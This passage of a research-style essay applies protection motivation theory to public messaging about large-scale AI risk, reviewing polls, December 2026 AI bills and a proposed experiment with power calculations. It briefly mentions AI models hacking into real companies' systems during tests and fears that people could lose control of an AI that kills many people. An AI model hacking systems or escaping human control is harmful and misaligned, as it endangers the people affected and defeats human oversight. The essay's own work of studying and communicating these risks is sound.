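Researchers have applied PMT and the EPPM to AI, but mainly to dangers that a person can deal with alone. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) uses the EPPM to help justify a questionnaire about perceived threats from AI, where the typical threat is a system that rejects someone's credit application. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) uses PMT to study whether students will check what a chatbot has written. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) covers warnings attached to chatbots' health advice and distinguishes information about a risk from information about what to do.

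A student who checks a chatbot's references protects her own essay whether or not her classmates do the same, just as a smoker who quits protects his own health. Writing letters against nuclear war is different because its success depends on other people acting too, and the same is true of campaigning for safer AI. These studies therefore cannot show what would lead anyone to join such a campaign.

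No experiment appears to have varied both threat and efficacy in a message about AI's large-scale risks, at least among recent preprints. The advice to pair an AI warning with a workable action therefore rests on evidence from other topics.

### A danger that people use every day

About one American adult in four uses a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), whereas few Americans in 1983 had any good personal experience with nuclear weapons. Under PMT, the usefulness of AI would count among the rewards of inaction. Daily use may also lower the perceived threat, since a program that helps with everyday tasks doesn't seem likely to cause a global catastrophe.

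So far, using AI does not seem to reassure people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about AI's future effects. Wealthy countries differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that using AI causes fear, but it counts against the idea that familiarity removes it.

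The rewards also matter less than the comparison with smoking suggests. A smoker has to give up cigarettes, but a person can write to Congress about AI safety and keep using chatbots. She loses something only if the policy she supports would delay or remove products she values. The rewards should therefore be a bigger obstacle to a campaign for a permanent ban than to one for safety tests. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) fits this, since Americans in that September poll wanted to slow development but not stop it. Nuclear weapons also had a perceived benefit, as a deterrent.

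### No equivalent of the freeze

In the 1980s a campaigner could end a frightening speech by asking for a mutual freeze, which 77 percent of people supported in one study. People worried about AI want different things. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Sputnik reported that in the Politico poll 48 percent supported a pause and 31 percent preferred to continue.

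Voters also disagree about who should act. A December 2025 poll for Fox News found that men and voters over 65 preferred Congress to control AI development, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself. Fox News (2026) found voters split 51 to 49 in May on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. A nuclear freeze was mutual by definition, so a comparable agreement on AI would begin with about half of voters doubtful about coordinating with other countries.

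However, Americans agree more on one AI demand than they did on the nuclear freeze. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Some of that support probably comes from the demand's vagueness. It was clear from the word "freeze" what would happen to the weapons, but "independent safety standards" leaves open who writes the standards, how strict they are and what happens to a company that fails them. Support may shrink once a bill settles those questions and its opponents start advertising.

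Opponents of AI rules argue much as supporters of deterrence once did. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, summarises their view that premature rules would sacrifice economic gains and let China gain strategic ground. A reader who accepts this may respond to a warning about powerful AI by wanting America to build it first. In the Politico poll, 43 percent would accept falling behind other countries in return for safer systems, but 37 percent would accept the risks to keep the lead.

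### Which findings transfer?

The nuclear findings may carry over because AI risk resembles nuclear war in two ways. No one can escape either danger alone, and many people who take the danger seriously still give it little attention. Fox and Schofield's finding that salience leads people to sign petitions does not depend on the technical details of nuclear weapons. Neither does the difference between thinking that petitions work and thinking that one's own signature counts. The climate experiments also suggest that messages can produce political action on a shared problem other than war.

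One reason to doubt that the nuclear findings carry over to AI is that most are correlations among Americans in the 1980s, many of them students. Ratings of severity may also have varied too little to reveal an effect that would be visible for AI, where people disagree more about what the technology could do. Nuclear campaigners had a threat that everyone recognised and, for much of the decade, a demand that most people supported. AI campaigners may have neither, and a message that tries to establish the threat, explain the remedy and give people confidence in politics has to do far more than a leaflet for the nuclear freeze did.

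The extra room for threat information could also either strengthen or weaken people's motivation to act. Suppose the woman in the earlier example rates the severity of an AI catastrophe at 0.95, its probability at 0.05 and the response efficacy of a campaign for safety standards at 0.2. A message that raises the probability to 0.3 multiplies her motivation by six under Rogers's original product rule, from 0.0095 to 0.057. Under the EPPM formula, if danger control starts at an efficacy of 0.3, the same message makes her six times as averse to acting. The nuclear studies don't show which would happen, because threat had so little room to rise in most of them. The health experiments make a large backlash unlikely on average, but they included few people without hope.

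The nuclear studies are more useful for deciding what to ask an AI audience than for predicting its answers. They give good reason to measure severity separately from probability, and confidence in a policy separately from confidence in one's own influence. But they did not establish that efficacy matters more than severity even for nuclear war, so they give no reason to assume that it will for AI risk. The climate megastudy is a better guide to the likely size of an effect.

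## How would one write and test an AI risk message that pairs threat with action?

Antinuclear campaigners needed the same kind of message and had detailed advice on writing one. In *Scared stiff*, their 1986 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti urged activists to stop frightening people and to appeal to anger, love, hope and action. Sandman, a journalism professor at Rutgers University, had worked on communication for the freeze movement. The movement's standard speech described a warhead exploding over the listeners' town. Somebody interrupted one such talk to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

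Sandman and Valenti thought that fear speeches would further numb people who were already terrified or numb, but they called this a wager. Two reviews had found that more frightening messages persuaded people more. Sandman and Valenti replied that the reviewed studies had mostly tested calm people on subjects like tooth-brushing and seat belts, and that almost nobody had tested frightening messages on people who were already terrified or numb.

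The evidence for the four positive appeals was uneven. For anger, they relied on a study by Frank and Nash, who found that the most characteristic emotions of peace activists in the early 1960s were fear and anger. This finding supports fear as much as anger, and it describes people who had already joined. The climate megastudy now provides better support for anger. For love, they cited Powell's small experiment, in which threats to the family persuaded people better than threats to the listener, but a threat to someone's family is still a fear appeal. Powell was promoting community fallout shelters, which they acknowledged was ironic.

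Hope, in which they included efficacy, had the most research behind it. They cited Tyler and McGraw's comparison of activists with other people and a 1982 review by Sutton. Sutton found strong evidence that people are more willing to act on solutions they consider effective, regardless of how frightened they are, but only inconsistent support for the idea that people can accept more fear when the solution looks good. That second idea is close to the interaction that would justify pairing threat with action.

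Sutton's review supported giving people specific instructions for action. The rest of the advice on action came from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done, and from the experience of petition-gatherers, who noticed that people were more willing to read the leaflet after signing than before.

Two years earlier, in Jones's interview *Nukes, the Freeze, and Public Opinion* (1984), Sandman had called it a "hunch" that activists differed from other people in their sense of efficacy, and described these ideas as "still only speculations". Sandman added that a proper test would require saying in advance what would happen if the hunch was wrong.

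### A sample message

The sample below keeps the threat that Sandman and Valenti wanted to play down, because many people still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas by 1985 most Americans knew what a nuclear war would do. The message opens with something that has already happened, following one of their more tentative suggestions, that people may act more readily on a probable danger than on an unthinkable one. They thought campaigns against drunk driving seemed to work better when they stressed losing a licence rather than losing a life, though they called the evidence scanty.

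For the action in the message, a campaigner in December 2026 could choose among three proposals in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and models must meet government safety standards |
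| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |

Targeted News Service dates Schiff's announcement to 3 December. The current Congress ends in early January and unpassed bills will lapse, so a letter written now is in effect about next year's version. The sample uses the SAFE AI Act because it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It is included as an example of an available action, not as a recommendation to support the bill.

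> During tests in 2026, AI models hacked into real companies' systems. AI companies are now trying to build far more capable models, and some researchers fear that people could lose control of one and that it could kill a great many people, or everyone. Nobody knows how likely that is. In a survey of machine learning researchers that predates today's models, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some experts put the chance much higher, and others think it is close to zero. Members of Congress from both parties are drafting the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test powerful models and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and many of them call AI a priority. The bill may still fail, and President Trump could veto it. Most of it would take 18 months to start, and critics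 say such rules protect big companies and help China. Your letter is very unlikely to decide the outcome alone, but your representative will have to take a position and can only consider the letters people send. Search online for "find your representative" and enter your ZIP code on the House website. If your district elected someone new in November, wait until January. Open the contact form and write that you live in the district, whether you want your representative to support the SAFE AI Act, and one reason. Three sentences are enough.

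The four paragraphs cover severity, probability, response efficacy and self-efficacy, in that order. The hacking incidents come from a press release by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the 5 percent comes from the survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention. In the release, the co-sponsor Don Beyer asks for further input on the bill, chiefly from experts and safety leaders, so a message claiming that Congress had asked the public to write in would exaggerate.

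### How much hope is honest?

The November elections provide most of the evidence that political action on AI might work. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Communities voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Two campaign groups that Gage classes as AI populists opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) expected Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards in the first few months of 2027.

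It is harder to say how much of this happened because voters cared about AI. Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The exit poll cannot settle the question. It combined AI with data centres, so it may include voters whose main complaint was their electricity bill, and people who call an issue a major factor might have voted the same way without it. Campaign groups can also pick opponents who already look likely to lose, so their wins may not show that they changed votes.

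Public support may not become law either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and said President Trump still opposed regulation. Both reports predate the November election, in which Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

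With 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would need 11 to override a veto, which takes 67 votes. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expected the party to divide over what to pass. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

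The law might also come too late. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the same journalists reported that some people in AI safety had given up on policy because AI might be able to train its own successors without human help as early as summer 2027. The journalists thought it was too early to give up.

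None of this evidence is about letters. Voters decide a local ballot measure themselves, so 40 wins out of 41 show that voting can stop a data centre, but a letter to Congress asks someone else to decide. Nuclear campaigners learned this difference from the freeze referenda. Sandman told Jones that 11 million people had voted for them in 1982, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. A writer can honestly report the data centre votes as a sign that politicians have reason to listen on AI, but not as proof that letters work, so the sample leaves them out.

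Half of the sample's third paragraph gives reasons for doubt, which probably makes the message less persuasive. The most successful message in the climate megastudy described campaigns that had won. Without the doubts, every sentence in the sample could still be true, but the message would mislead readers who had no other source on the bill's chances. Overselling may also lose a movement supporters later. Sandman and Valenti thought that the freeze campaign had attracted millions of people by offering credible hope, and that some of them had become inactive again by 1985, when they could no longer place that hope in the freeze.

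The 5 percent figure could make some readers less worried. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and a much lower number may bring their estimate down. Under protection motivation theory, they should then be less motivated to act. If their estimate really is too high, an honest campaigner would still give them the lower figure rather than quote only the experts who give high ones.

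Critics will dispute other claims besides the number. Someone can accept everything the message says about AI hacking into a company and still think it is fantasy that AI could kill everyone, which is a much larger claim. Others accept the danger but oppose the bill. According to Gage, the technology investors and executives who oppose strict rules expect AI to bring abundance and think that regulation entrenches the leading companies. The sample message lets readers write against the bill, which loses the campaigner some letters of support but makes the message easier to defend.

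### Action that feels effective and isn't

Sandman and Valenti wanted first steps to be easy, public and effective in the eyes of the people who took them. Writing a letter takes five minutes and signing a petition takes one, so both are easy. But people can feel effective without having any effect. Sandman came close to conceding this in the interview with Jones, when he said that people feel less powerless once they do something, even at random. If so, the feeling is no evidence that the action helped, and a campaign could satisfy thousands of people without influencing Congress.

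Sandman and Valenti had two answers. They warned that a success builds hope only if it is not "too sadly disproportionate to the nuclear threat", which rules out the emptiest gestures. They also expected small actions to lead to larger ones, because people who have signed a petition look for reasons to justify signing it, learn more and then do more. But it is just as plausible that people who have signed will feel they have done their share and do no more.

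To find out which happens, a researcher could offer a petition to a random half of the participants and, two weeks later, ask everyone to write a letter. If the half offered the petition wrote more letters than the other half, the petition would have worked as a first step. If they wrote fewer, it would have made them less willing to act again.

To test whether letters achieve anything, researchers have to randomize districts rather than people. A campaign could send its message to residents of a randomly chosen half of the 435 House districts and count how many representatives from each half later co-sponsor the bill. If 10 percent would co-sponsor it anyway, the test would need about 200 districts in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. The House has just enough districts for that, but the test would probably miss a smaller effect.

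### Four messages and a control group

To find out whether threat and efficacy strengthen each other, a researcher has to vary them separately. The simplest design is a 2 × 2 with four groups. The first group reads the whole sample message. The second reads the two threat paragraphs and a neutral description of the bill. The third reads the argument that acting could help, without the threat paragraphs, and the fourth reads only the neutral description. All four texts should be about the same length. Everyone should also get the same instructions for writing a letter, so that the groups differ in their reasons to write but not in whether they know how.

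A fifth group, the control, reads about something unrelated and then gets the same description and instructions. It is included because salience alone produced more signatures in Fox and Schofield's 1989 experiment. If the fourth group writes more letters than the control group, reading about AI beforehand has an effect of its own, which the researcher should not attribute to threat or efficacy.

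The researcher also needs to check that the texts changed the intended beliefs. Participants should rate how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, whether the bill would reduce the danger, whether letters could help to pass it, whether their own letter would matter and whether they feel able to write one. Writing a letter can change the ratings that follow it, but asking for the ratings first may prompt people to write. The researcher could ask a random half of participants before they have the chance to write and the other half afterwards, then compare the two groups.

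The main outcome should be a letter that the researchers actually deliver, as in the climate megastudy. They should count letters for and against the bill separately, because a frightening message could produce more of both. Two weeks later they should ask about beliefs again and offer a second, harder action, such as attending a representative's town hall meeting. Only a quarter of participants replied to the megastudy's follow-up, and at that rate a study must recruit four people for every follow-up reply it needs. Giving each participant a personal link to the letter form would partly solve this problem, because the researchers could count later letters even from people who don't answer the survey.

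### How many people would it take?

Suppose that the outcome is a score with a standard deviation of 1, and that each group has *n* people. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of √(2/*n*), which is roughly how far chance typically moves it. With the usual two-sided 5 percent test, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of reaching that point, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. For a true difference of *d*,

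*n* = 2 × (2.80 / *d*)²

When *d* is 0.2, *n* is 2 × 14² = 392 people per group.

Testing the claim that threat and efficacy strengthen each other requires a larger study. The researcher measures the effect of the efficacy paragraph with the threat and without it, then subtracts the second effect from the first. This calculation uses four averages instead of two, and each adds chance error, so the standard error is √(4/*n*) and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects therefore requires 784 people in each of the four cells, or 3,136 altogether, plus the control group.

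| Comparison | Size of effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.20 | 392 per group |
| Two groups | 0.16 | 613 per group |
| Difference between differences | 0.20 | 784 per cell |
| Difference between differences | 0.10 | 3,136 per cell |

An effect of 0.2 is an optimistic target. The second row uses the best climate message's effect on political advocacy, before adjustment for dropouts.

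Letters also carry less information than a score, because each person either writes or doesn't. If 10 percent of people write in each of three cells and 15 percent write in the cell that combines threat with efficacy, the researcher needs about 1,250 people per cell to detect the interaction reliably.

Fox and Schofield had 111 students. A comparison between two halves of that sample had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.53 standard deviations, but only about an 18 percent chance of detecting one of 0.2. For the same 80 percent chance, an interaction between two factors would have had to be about 1.06 standard deviations, larger than nearly any effect in the research on fear appeals. An interaction of 0.2 would have reached significance about 8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if there were no interaction. Their failure to establish an interaction therefore provides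 almost no evidence about whether one exists.

### Results that would count against efficacy

The researcher should follow Sandman's advice and write down what each outcome would mean before seeing the results, because a supporter of efficacy can explain away almost any result afterward.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The efficacy paragraph convinces people that writing would help, but they write no more letters | Against the efficacy account |
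| The paragraph adds as many letters without the threat as with it | Efficacy matters, but the two do not strengthen each other |
| The threat alone produces fewer letters than the neutral text | For the EPPM |
| All four AI texts produce equally many letters, and more than the control | For salience |
| The paragraph does not change anyone's beliefs about efficacy | A failed message, and no test of the theory |

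The first result would damage the theory most, provided that the right belief had changed. Readers might become more confident in the bill while still thinking their own letter is pointless, and Schatz's work suggests that confidence in one's own part may be what matters. If both kinds of confidence rose but the number of letters did not, supporters of the theory would have little left to defend it with. The last result would not refute the theory, but it would still be bad news for campaigners, who can only influence efficacy through messages like this one.

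The researcher also needs to define "no more letters", because a small study can miss a real effect. With 784 people per cell and a score as the outcome, an estimated interaction of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.14. This would rule out the 0.2 the researcher was looking for, but not 0.1. The researcher should decide before collecting data whether an effect that small would be worth a campaigner's time.
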